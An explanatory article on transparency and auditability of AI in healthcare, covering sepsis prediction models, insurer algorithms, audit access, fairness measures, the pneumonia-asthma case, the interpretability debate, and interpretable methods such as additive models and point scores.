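# Transparency requirements for AI in healthcare decisions: auditable models and black boxes

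## What makes a medical algorithm auditable, and what makes it a black box?

A medical algorithm is a procedure, now usually software, that takes in data about a patient and returns a score, a category, a passage of text or a recommendation. Hospitals use these algorithms to identify patients who may be getting worse and to decide which scans a radiologist should read first. Insurers and public programmes use them to set care budgets and review treatment requests. Long before such software existed, doctors added up risk points on paper, and anyone could check the sum. Many newer systems can't be checked this way, either because the calculation is too large for a person to follow or because the owner won't disclose it. Both kinds are usually called black boxes. A system is auditable if someone independent of its owner can get enough access to its outputs, data, documents or internal workings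 to find its faults. A black box may still be auditable, because an outsider can sometimes find a model's faults even when nobody can follow its calculation.

### The systems and how widely they are used

Sepsis, organ failure caused by infection, kills many hospital patients, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose electronic health record is used in about half of US hospitals, supplies a risk score for sepsis called the Epic Sepsis Model. It scores every patient in the emergency department or on a ward from 0 to 100, updates the score every 15 minutes, and triggers an alert when the score passes a cut-off. In August 2025, 731 hospitals ran the second version and more than 100 health care organisations still ran the first, according to Epic's own count, cited in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues,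 2026).

An image classifier works on pixels instead of chart entries. Software from the company Aidoc, for example, checks CT scans of the head for bleeding and moves suspected cases up the radiologist's queue. Language models for clinicians, such as the chatbot OpenEvidence, take a typed question, such as which antibiotic suits a patient with failing kidneys, and return prose with references to the medical literature. Free text is harder to mark right or wrong than a score, and rewording the question can change the answer.

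The best-known tool used by an insurer is nH Predict, which UnitedHealth used in connection with nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The patients had Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public insurance for older people. Patients' families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company relied on the algorithm to refuse care. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. The suit was still running in September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* by the industry critic Potter (2026). KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that the government's Medicare program has also hired technology companies in six states to apply AI to prior authorization, the approval that an insurer must give before it will cover certain treatments.

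*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of the 2,203 hospitals that answered a national survey between April and October 2025 used some kind of AI. Seventy percent used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, 55% to help read medical images, and 54% to support clinicians' decisions. Generative AI, which includes language models, was in use at 77% of hospitals, up from 32% a year earlier, mostly in software that writes up visits from recordings. Among hospitals with predictive tools, 74% had some from the supplier of their health record software, 68% had some from other vendors, and 55% had some of their own.

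Individual doctors have adopted AI just as fast. In an American Medical Association survey of 1,692 doctors, 81% used AI at work, up from 38% in 2023 (HIT Consultant, 2026). *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a November survey in which many physicians used AI to review the literature and make clinical decisions, but worried about its accuracy.

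The best figures on insurers come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state insurance regulators. In its *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, with answers due in January 2025, 84% of 93 large companies used AI. Of the 76 that sold individual medical policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to approve prior authorizations, and 29 of those had it in production. Only nine were using, planning or exploring AI to deny them, with four in production. These figures overstate the difference between approving and denying, because a tool that approves some requests immediately and sends the rest to a human reviewer also determines who waits. The survey excluded scorecards and point tables that follow fixed rules, so it provides little information about the simplest formulas that insurers use.

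### Complexity and secrecy

A model can be a black box because of its size and form, or because its owner keeps it private. These causes often occur together, but either can occur alone.

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was simple. It was a logistic regression, which computes

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ.

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as age or heart rate, and each b is a fixed weight. The formula multiplies each fact by its weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A nurse with a calculator and the list of weights could check any score, but Epic kept the model proprietary.

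Idaho offers an even plainer case. Its Medicaid programme, which pays for the care of people with low incomes or disabilities, sent an assessor to interview each person with a developmental disability. The assessor typed the answers into an Excel spreadsheet, which calculated how much the person could spend on services that year. When budgets fell, by as much as 40% according to the people affected, their lawyers asked how the state had calculated them. State officials replied that the formula was a trade secret but later backed away from that claim, the Associated Press (2016) reported. The ACLU, the civil liberties organisation whose lawyers brought the case, recalls that a judge ordered disclosure within a couple of weeks of the filing.

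Google's MedGemma, released in 2025, has the opposite problem. It is a family of medical models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are numbers adjusted in training that serve the same role as the b's above. Anyone who accepts the licence can download all the parameters, but nobody can follow how they combine to produce a given answer. A court order like the one that opened Idaho's spreadsheet therefore could not make MedGemma readable.

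The second version of Epic's model is complex and proprietary. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as an ensemble of gradient-boosted trees that each hospital trains on its own records. A tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient's temperature is above 38.5 °C or whether the patient is over 65. Boosting adds up many trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. A person could hardly follow the sum of several hundred trees, even though any single tree is readable.

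### Transparency, interpretability, explanation

Transparency is the broadest term in this debate. It covers whatever a system's owner discloses, including the system's existence, its purpose, the data that went into it, its test results, and perhaps its code. An owner can disclose all of this and still sell a model that no one can interpret.

Interpretability is narrower and is a property of the model itself. A person can follow how an interpretable model's inputs produce each output. The logistic regression above is interpretable, at least if it has few inputs and the reader has the weights.

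A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. Suppose a sepsis alert lists fast heart rate and low blood pressure as its reasons. If a logistic regression produced the alert, the reasons can be the largest terms in its sum, which are part of the calculation. If several hundred decision trees produced it, another procedure has to estimate which inputs mattered, and the estimate may be wrong. The clinician sees the same reasons in both cases. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed.

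How auditable a medical algorithm is depends on what an auditor can access. A model whose inner workings are hidden but whose results are well recorded may be easier to audit than a published model with no record of its results.

### What an examiner may have access to

With **outputs only**, the examiner can submit cases and see the model's results. The examiner can change one entry in a made-up record, such as the patient's race or type of insurance, and see whether the score changes. Writers on auditing call this "black-box access", a term that describes the examiner's view and so applies even to models that are readable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this should be the minimum level of access, since it provides concrete evidence about the particular system, works for any type of model, and lets the examiner test situations before they arise. In medicine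 it leaves a large gap, because the examiner can learn that the model scored a patient at 12 but not whether the patient had sepsis.

The documents used to audit a medical algorithm include the description of the training data, the intended use, the developer's own test results and sometimes the code. Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024) call access to such documents "outside-the-box" access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and value it because it lets auditors scrutinise the development process and target their tests better.

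**Patient data with outcomes** allow an outcome audit, which compares the model's outputs with what happened to patients in each group, without examining the model's internal workings. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second version this way, comparing its scores with the later course of 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems.

**Internals** are the model's weights and the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. An examiner with access to them can trace which parts of an image drive a classification, search more efficiently for inputs that make the model fail, or retrain it to see what changes. Bucknall and colleagues call this "white-box" access.

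*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* ranks forms of access by how close they bring the auditor to rebuilding the system. Data on patient outcomes does not fit on that scale. A hospital with patient records can often tell which patients a model fails without seeing inside it, but this is impossible for someone who has all of MedGemma's weights and no records. People disagree about whether an audit needs access to the model's internals or to outcomes, and the two can serve different purposes. Outcome tests at several health systems showed that the first version of Epic's model performed poorly. The list of inputs then helped explain why, because the model had used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection.

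### Measuring performance, overall and by group

Most of the evidence on medical algorithms consists of a few measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is.

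At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues set the cut-off so that the second version of Epic's sepsis model caught 60% of sepsis cases, and found a specificity of 83%. About 4% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis. Among 1,000 such patients, 41 would have sepsis and the model would flag 25 of them. It would also flag 17% of the other 959, which makes 163 false alarms. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, is therefore 25 out of 188, or 13%.

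AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. It requires no cut-off, and a score of 0.5 is guessing while 1 is perfect. Developers often quote AUROC, but it can mislead on its own. Epic's model reached 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet flagged patients were more likely to have sepsis in Oregon (26%) than in Cleveland (20%), because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon. The review *Transforming sepsis management* accordingly calls for sensitivity and positive predictive value at the alert threshold clinicians would use. The threshold needed to reach a given sensitivity also varies between hospitals. Catching 60% of cases required a cut-off of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

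Measured performance also depends on how cases are counted. The Michigan AUROC of 0.82 is based on treating each hospital stay as one case. When Wong and colleagues instead judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROC fell to 0.75 and the positive predictive value to 2%.

A model is well calibrated when the risks it predicts match how often the condition occurs. If it predicts a 20% risk for each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should turn out to have the condition. A model that is well calibrated overall can still be poorly calibrated for a particular group of patients.

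The invented figures below show how a good average can hide such a failure. A model screens 1,000 patients for a disease that affects one in ten patients in each group.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Ill and flagged | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Ill and missed | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Well but flagged | 36 | 5 | 41 |
| Well and not flagged | 684 | 175 | 859 |
| Accuracy (share of correct results) | 94.5% | 92.5% | 94.1% |
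| Positive predictive value | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% | 82% |

Overall accuracy is 94%, but a model that flagged nobody would score 90%. Accuracy is nearly the same in both groups, and a flagged patient is equally likely to be ill in either. However, the model misses 10% of ill patients in group A and 50% in group B. Because group B is small, its misses barely affect the average.

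Checking calibration within each group reveals the problem if the model gives every unflagged patient the same risk, say 2%. That is right for the two groups combined, where 18 of the 877 unflagged patients are ill, but the true figure is 1.2% in group A and 5.4% in group B. The developer could fix this by having the model report each group's true figure for its unflagged patients. The model would then be calibrated in both groups but would still miss half of the ill patients in group B.

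So no single measure settles whether a model treats two groups alike, and where the disease is more common in one group than in the other, the measures pull against each other. With p for the share of patients who are ill and PPV for positive predictive value, the definitions give

false-alarm rate = sensitivity × (1 − PPV)/PPV × p/(1 − p).

If the outcome a model predicts is more common in one group than in another, and the model both misses cases and raises false alarms, its sensitivity, positive predictive value and false-alarm rate cannot all be equal across the two groups. An auditor therefore has to decide which error does more harm. For a sepsis alert, it is mainly the missed case. For a tool that flags insurance claims for refusal, it is the false alarm, because a patient then goes without covered care.

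Figures from real disputes often match none of these measures. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*). If that is right, it is damning for the appealed denials, but those were probably the weaker ones, and the figure doesn't measure the error rate for the rest.

Every count in the table also depends on knowing who was ill. In practice the auditor relies on a label, the recorded stand-in for the illness that developers train the model to predict. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic if staff had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, and a score of organ function had worsened by two points or more. A patient whose doctors never suspected an infection does not meet that definition, however ill. If doctors overlook infection more often in one group,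 the label measures sepsis less accurately for that group, a problem called label bias. The audit then counts the overlooked patients as healthy, so when the model also fails to flag them, the audit records a correct result.

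## Why demand that high-stakes medical models be open to inspection, and why not?

Hospitals record deaths far more reliably than they record sepsis, so a model that predicts death is trained on more accurate labels than most medical models, but it can still give dangerous advice. The standard example comes from pneumonia models built in the 1990s, and both supporters and opponents of mandatory inspection cite it.

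### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a research project compared methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Home treatment costs less and spares patients the dangers of a hospital stay. The best predictor was a neural network, a model made of many interconnected weighted sums that nobody can follow. On one set of patients it reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project nevertheless decided not to use it on patients.

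Another program in the project produced if-then rules from the same kind of data, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so the researchers asked them about the rule. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals tended to admit them at once, often straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than average.

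If hospitals had used the model to decide admissions, they would have sent people with asthma home because of their low risk scores, depriving them of the treatment that had made those scores low. Ordinary testing would miss this problem. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die under intensive treatment and 20% would die at home. The records contain only treated patients, so the model predicts 5%. Tests on further records confirm that prediction, and the model is perfectly calibrated even within the asthmatic group. If hospitals then send 1,000 such patients home, 200 die instead of 50. An outcome audit would find the fault only by counting those deaths.

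The researchers knew how to correct what the neural network had learned about asthma, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients. They worried about what else it had learned. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk without anyone noticing. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct that by changing a single weight.

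Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to the data with a generalised additive model. This replaces each fixed weight of a logistic regression with a curve:

z = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ) + a few terms for pairs of facts.

The model converts z into a risk as logistic regression does. Each f is a graph that a doctor can look at. For example, the age curve is at about +0.35 for an 86-year-old patient, which multiplies the odds of dying by e^0.35, or about 1.4. The model used 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients and ten pairs of those facts, so it had 56 graphs in all.

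The asthma graph showed a lower risk, as expected. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, though the 1990s project had not recognised either condition as a problem. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more intensive care explains these two patterns as well. Caruana believes that the old neural network had also learned the chest pain pattern.

An examiner with access only to the neural network's outputs could have found the asthma effect, but only by suspecting asthma or by testing all 46 inputs, and then perhaps the 1,035 possible pairs. In the readable model, anyone who looked through the graphs could see the effect.

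### What inspection is meant to achieve

The pneumonia case supports the argument that somebody should read a model before it decides who gets treatment. Records of past care contain patterns that are true of the past but would harm patients if they guided new decisions. Testing a model on more of the same records can't expose those patterns, because they hold there too, but clinicians can recognise at least some of them in a model they can read. The argument is strong, though it doesn't establish how many dangerous patterns a reader would miss.

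Inspection is also supposed to keep someone answerable. A physician responsible for a decision must be able to give reasons for it. A black box provides none, so a physician who follows one cannot properly answer for the result. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) replies that physicians already answer for their use of MRI scanners, whose inner workings few of them could explain. The comparison is only partly convincing, since a radiologist can study and dispute a scan, whereas a risk score of 12 offers nothing further to study.

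The difficulty is worst when the doctor and the machine disagree. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a specialist who favours one treatment while a neural network recommends another. The specialist could ask a colleague to defend a conflicting opinion, but cannot question the network. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma identify three proposals in the debate: the clinician should defer to the system, overrule it, or ask another human.

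If patients have a right to contest decisions about their care, someone owes them the information they need to do so. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that patients need to know how the system uses their data, how accurate it is, what biases it may have, and how it divides the work with clinicians. Their later chapter, *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (2022), expands this into 14 specific requirements. Little of this requires a model whose inner workings people can understand, since a patient could learn all four things about a neural network if someone had audited it.

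In October 2026 *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* argued that people should be able to question the objective a system optimises as well as its result. Questioning the objective would have exposed the problem with the pneumonia models without any graphs. The models predicted death under the care that hospitals usually gave, but the project was meant to identify patients who could do without hospital care.

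In some disputes, a patient's family does need the reasons. When doctors propose to stop treating a gravely ill patient, relatives want to know whether the treatment can't work or the hospital wants to save money. For this reason, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) called unreadable models poorly suited to such disputes, but allowed that greater accuracy might make up for this drawback.

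Even a good explanation doesn't give a patient the power to refuse AI or change its recommendation. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, also from 2026, points out that a right to refuse AI is meaningful only if a reasonable alternative exists. A patient who wants to contest a recommendation also needs a human with the authority to change it.

Informed consent is a weaker argument for readable models. It holds that patients must be told whatever would matter to a reasonable person's decision, and that the reasoning behind a recommendation matters. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, accept the first premise as the legal standard, but note that doctors don't usually mention automatic heart-trace readers or rule-based risk scores, although these also affect treatment. Consent to a drug has never required an explanation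 of how the drug works. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, add that patients regularly agree to treatment for illnesses whose cause is unknown.

Gerdes (2025) objects that using opaque models risks a "double paternalism", in which the doctor follows the tool without understanding it and the patient then follows the doctor. The objection is serious when the doctor has no independent view of the case. Otherwise, the patient can still hear and question the doctor's reasons.

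### Rudin's rule

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Rudin counts secret models as black boxes, so this rule would require replacing the first Epic Sepsis Model with a published model if one were equally accurate. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

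Rudin argues that a company can profit from a complicated secret model while someone else suffers from its mistakes, so it has too little reason to keep the model simple or check it carefully. Complexity also makes clerical errors more likely. COMPAS, a secret score that US courts use to predict reoffending, requires more than 130 entries. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%.

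People who can inspect a model can also see what it leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge has to consider it separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A doctor who can see how a sepsis score is calculated can more easily account for something the record lacks, such as how ill the patient looks.

Rudin concedes that applying the rule too broadly could drive companies away from useful work. The rule also doesn't cover a black box that is slightly more accurate than any readable model, so how often it applies depends on how often readable models are as accurate as black boxes, which experiments must determine.

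The words "equally well" in Rudin's rule pose a harder problem. Asthma is associated with survival in the pneumonia records, so a model that uses this association will tend to fit the records slightly better than one from which a doctor has removed it. Comparing the two on those records would favour the dangerous model. Rudin's rule therefore requires testing how a model performs in the decision it will guide, which opponents of the rule also ask for.

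### The case for trusting what works

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus, nor any trend towards one over six years. They identify the philosopher Alex John London as the leading opponent of requiring explainability.

London begins by pointing out that doctors often don't know how a disease develops or why a treatment works. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabilizer for decades without a settled explanation of how it works, and they prescribed aspirin for pain long before anyone understood its mechanism. Doctors have also often relied on theories that proved wrong. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies, removing the chest muscles along with the breast, because they believed that taking more tissue would stop cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that smaller operations served patients as well. An experienced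 doctor's judgement is also hard to inspect, since much of it rests on associations the doctor couldn't fully explain.

Opponents of this demand argue that patients should judge a model as they judge a drug, by whether careful tests show that it works. If a black box is more accurate than the readable alternative, they say, insisting on the readable one means missed diagnoses and needless tests. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

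London also rejects the usual lesson of the asthma case, arguing that the model correctly predicted who dies under standard care and that the mistake was using it to answer a different question. A hospital could use it to find patients who need more than standard care. Caruana partly agrees that the model's use matters, saying it would suit an insurer setting aside money for future claims but would be wrong for deciding whom to admit. London would restrict each model to the decisions it has been validated for. London adds that with fuller treatment records, even a simple model would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. That holds only if the records include enough asthmatic patients who went without it. If hospitals admitted nearly all asthmatic patients to intensive care, more detail about their treatment wouldn't help.

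Validation could have caught the asthma error, but only in a trial that let the model decide admissions and harmed some patients as a result. The researchers in the 1990s were planning such a trial when they ruled out the neural network. Drug developers face a similar problem, so they test compounds in the laboratory and in animals before giving them to people. Inspecting a model could likewise be an easy check before a trial. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) also predicts a high need for explanation while a tool is in development or newly introduced.

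Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that preferring accurate black boxes to interpretable models may itself be a prejudice. An accurate output helps a patient only through what doctors and patients do with it. If clinicians ignore or misread a black box, a less accurate model that they understand may save more lives. Because this depends on how people behave, only trials that measure patients' health can settle it.

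Durán and Jongsma supply a theory of knowledge for London's side, which they call computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Suppose a program calculates chemotherapy doses. An oncologist may trust the dose without seeing how the program reached it, given enough evidence of four kinds:

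- checks against known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether the results survive changes in the model's assumptions
- a record of past successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

They also argue that transparency can't do what its supporters want. Anyone who builds a second algorithm to explain a black box needs a reason to trust the second algorithm, which is the original problem again. This is a good argument against post-hoc explanations, and Rudin makes similar complaints about them. It doesn't apply to the 2015 pneumonia model, which needs no second algorithm because its graphs are the calculation.

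Durán and Jongsma conclude that a model's reliability justifies believing its output, but they add that reliability isn't enough to justify acting on it. Two doctors can both believe a dependable alert that a premature baby may develop sepsis, yet one will give antibiotics at once and the other will wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

### When patients, hospitals or software change

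A tablet of lithium is the same drug in every hospital, but a model's performance depends on the local equipment, record-keeping and patients. Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen cite an eye-screening model that beat specialists during development but couldn't grade many of the photographs taken at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. The very different sepsis cut-offs in Michigan and Atlanta also reflect this dependence on local conditions.

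Blackman and Veerapen reply that an outsider can anticipate such failures from good records of how developers trained and tested a model, and that a readable model can fail in a new hospital too. Both points are fair, and they mean that one successful trial doesn't show a model will work in other hospitals, which need those records and some local testing.

The same problem arises over time within one hospital. Hatherley notes that patients and data can drift away from what a model learned when, for example, the hospital changes its record software, wealthier people move into the area, or a celebrity's diagnosis prompts many worried people to get checked. Developers respond by retraining the model, so a doctor who enters the same facts about two patients, one before the update and one after, may get different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't always better, because adding training data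 sometimes lowers accuracy overall or for the group that the model serves worst. Doctors also learn by experience when to rely on a tool, and an update can make that knowledge less reliable, so doctor and tool perform worse together until the doctor adjusts.

Local retraining also means that hospitals use different versions of a model at the same time. The second version of Epic's model is trained on each hospital's own records, so a test in Michigan, strictly speaking, evaluates only the Michigan version.

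Hatherley uses these facts to argue against reliabilism. Advice to defer to the doctor or the machine, whichever is more reliable, is useful only if someone knows which one is. The machine may do better than the doctor across the whole population but worse in the local community or for people with a particular disease. Each patient belongs to several such groups, and there may be no obvious reason to rely on the comparison for one group rather than another.

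Recent versions of reliabilism offer a possible answer. *Beyond transparency* (2025) treats reliability as a tendency to give good results over an appropriate range of cases, which is more than a good past record. In January 2026, *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* extended the theory to teams of people and AI, and described the reasons reliability provides as defeasible, meaning new evidence can override them. A software update or a move to another hospital could then be grounds to suspend trust until someone has checked the model again.

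This makes the theory more plausible but harder to apply. It also brings back some of the need for inspection, because clinicians have to recognise when a patient falls outside the range. A doctor will distrust a low score for an asthmatic patient if they know that the model treats asthma as protective, but otherwise they have no particular reason to.

### Reading a model without knowing the causes

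The doctors could spot the asthma problem because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Other graphs in the same model are harder to judge. In the graph for age, predicted risk jumps at 67 and again at 86, then falls after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The second might arise because doctors treat the very old differently, or because the data are sparse. They warn that the graphs show correlations, and that adding or removing one variable would change the graphs for other variables.

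*GAM Changer* (2021) found the odd age pattern in two kinds of black-box model trained on the same patients, where it was harder to detect. The readable model made the pattern easier to notice, but finding its cause would take separate research.

The same gap in knowledge limits repairs. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that removed the effect of asthma, so that asthmatic patients had the same predicted risk as otherwise similar people. It calls this a conservative choice because asthma probably raises the risk for patients who are not treated promptly. The data did not show the true effect, so the repaired model is safer than the original, but its predictions for asthmatic patients are still guesses.

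A confident reader could also make a model worse by removing a correct finding. If surgeons in the 1950s had seen in a readable model that patients did equally well after smaller breast operations, many would probably have assumed the finding was an error and removed it. London's warning about attractive theories applies to people who inspect models as much as to those who design treatments.

Inspecting a model can reveal some faults without any theory of disease. Caruana and colleagues investigated a strange shape in the pneumonia model's graph for heart rate and found that the records gave 91% of patients a heart rate of zero and none a rate between 40 and 120. Apparently staff had entered zero for anyone whose pulse was normal or unmeasured. A hospital that fed the model true readings would have been relying on its predictions in a range where it had no patient data.

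## Are models that people can read less accurate?

Whether a readable model can perform as well as a black box, which is the condition in Rudin's rule, depends on the kind of data. When a patient's record consists of named facts such as age, diagnoses and blood pressure, a readable model often matches the best black box or trails it by 0.01 or 0.02 in AUROC. For scans and brain recordings, the "readable" models that perform about as well as black boxes are built on a network that people can't read. No readable model can do what a language model does with free text.

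### Additive models

A generalised additive model, such as the 2015 pneumonia model, adds up one curve for each fact about the patient and a joint term for some pairs of facts. The joint terms let the model learn, for example, that a fever matters more at age 85 than at 25. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) points out that people can read each joint term as a heat map, a grid whose colours show the pair's effect on risk.

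A widely used way to fit these curves is the explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as free software. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes its central trick, which is to take the facts in turn:

1. The software starts with every curve flat, so all patients have the same predicted risk.
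2. It grows a shallow decision tree that may ask only about one fact, say age, and adds a small fraction of the tree's answer to the age curve.
3. It grows the next tree on another fact, such as heart rate, to predict the error that remains. It works through all the facts this way and then returns to age.
4. After many rounds it adds up all the age trees, which gives a single curve made of small steps, and does the same for every other fact.
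5. It searches for pairs of facts whose joint effect improves accuracy and fits a grid for each.

In ordinary boosting a single tree may mix age, pulse and sodium, so nobody can split the total into one graph per fact. Restricting each tree to one fact avoids this. Adding only a small fraction of each tree's output also helps when two facts overlap, as two measures of kidney function do, because it keeps the first one used from accounting for their whole shared effect. To score a patient by hand, a person reads one value off each graph and adds them up.

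The model can't fully capture an effect that depends on three or more facts together. For example, if a drug harms only old patients with weak kidneys, the harm depends on the drug, the patient's age and their kidney function, and terms that each combine two facts can only approximate it.

Graphing every part of a model also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the graphs. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair plots from boosting machines are often too jagged to check against medical knowledge. Koike's alternative limits each pair's effect to one smooth bump. On six benchmark datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as additive models with unrestricted pairs, so making the plots readable seems to reduce accuracy slightly.

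### Point scores

Doctors use point scores for bedside calculations. These scores assign small whole numbers to a few facts about the patient. CHADS₂ estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for a past stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older.

Developers have usually chosen the points by judgement or rounded the weights of a logistic regression. Rounding can badly distort the weights. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a regression with weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The strongest predictor then counts no more than the third, and the fourth no longer counts at all.

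RiskSLIM, a method that Rudin developed with Berk Ustun, searches for the best whole numbers directly. As Rudin sets out the problem, it looks for points between −10 and 10 that minimise

average of log(1 + e^(−yz)) + λ × (number of facts with non-zero points),

where z is the model's total for a patient, and y is 1 if the patient had the outcome and −1 if not. The average is low when the model gives high risks to the patients who had the outcome and low risks to the rest. λ sets the price of complexity, since the method keeps a fact only if it lowers the average by more than λ. The search is hard. Ten facts with 21 possible values each allow about 17 trillion combinations, and RiskSLIM has to rule out large blocks of them without checking each one. In tests by Liu and colleagues on a credit dataset, it failed to finish within 15 minutes for any score with more than one fact.

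Their own method, FasterRisk, takes minutes. It finds a good regression with few facts and decimal weights, then swaps facts in and out to collect others that are nearly as good. It multiplies each set of weights by a range of numbers before rounding, and rounds one weight at a time to limit the loss of accuracy. Doubling the weights in the example gives 2.90, 1.74, 1.66, 0.94, 0.46 and 0.30. Even simple rounding then produces 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, much closer to the original proportions. Dividing the total by the same multiplier recovers the risk. On six datasets, FasterRisk had a higher AUROC than RiskSLIM and the other methods compared.

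### A seizure score worked by hand

Critically ill patients with brain injuries can have seizures with no visible signs. Detecting them requires electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Monitoring often lasts a day or more and needs scarce equipment and specialists. *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (Struck, Ustun and colleagues, 2017) used RiskSLIM to work out which patients were most likely to have a seizure during monitoring. The study used 5,427 recordings from 4,772 patients at three hospitals, and the score could include at most six of the 24 facts considered.

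The result, 2HELPS2B, appears below with an invented patient who had a seizure on the way to hospital. His EEG shows sharp waves repeating 2.5 times a second on the left side of the brain.

| Finding | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| A repeating pattern faster than 2 per second (other than slow waves across the whole brain) | 1 | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 | 0 |
| Repeating discharges on one side or independently on both, or rhythmic slow waves on one side | 1 | 1 |
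| Extra fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of such a pattern | 1 | 0 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 3 |

The published risks follow the logistic formula with z = score − 3. For this patient z is 0, so the risk is 1 / (1 + e⁰), or 50%. Without the earlier seizure he would have two points and a risk of 27%.

*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres. The score's AUROC was 0.804, compared with 0.819 in the original data.

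| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Had a seizure, original patients | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| Had a seizure, new patients | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The predicted risks were close to the observed ones, except that in both groups the score understated the risk for patients with two points. Anyone with the table can see this and allow for it. The score also stayed calibrated when applied to the first hour of EEG. Struck and colleagues therefore recommended one hour of monitoring for patients with no points, 12 hours for those with one, and at least 24 hours for those with two or more.

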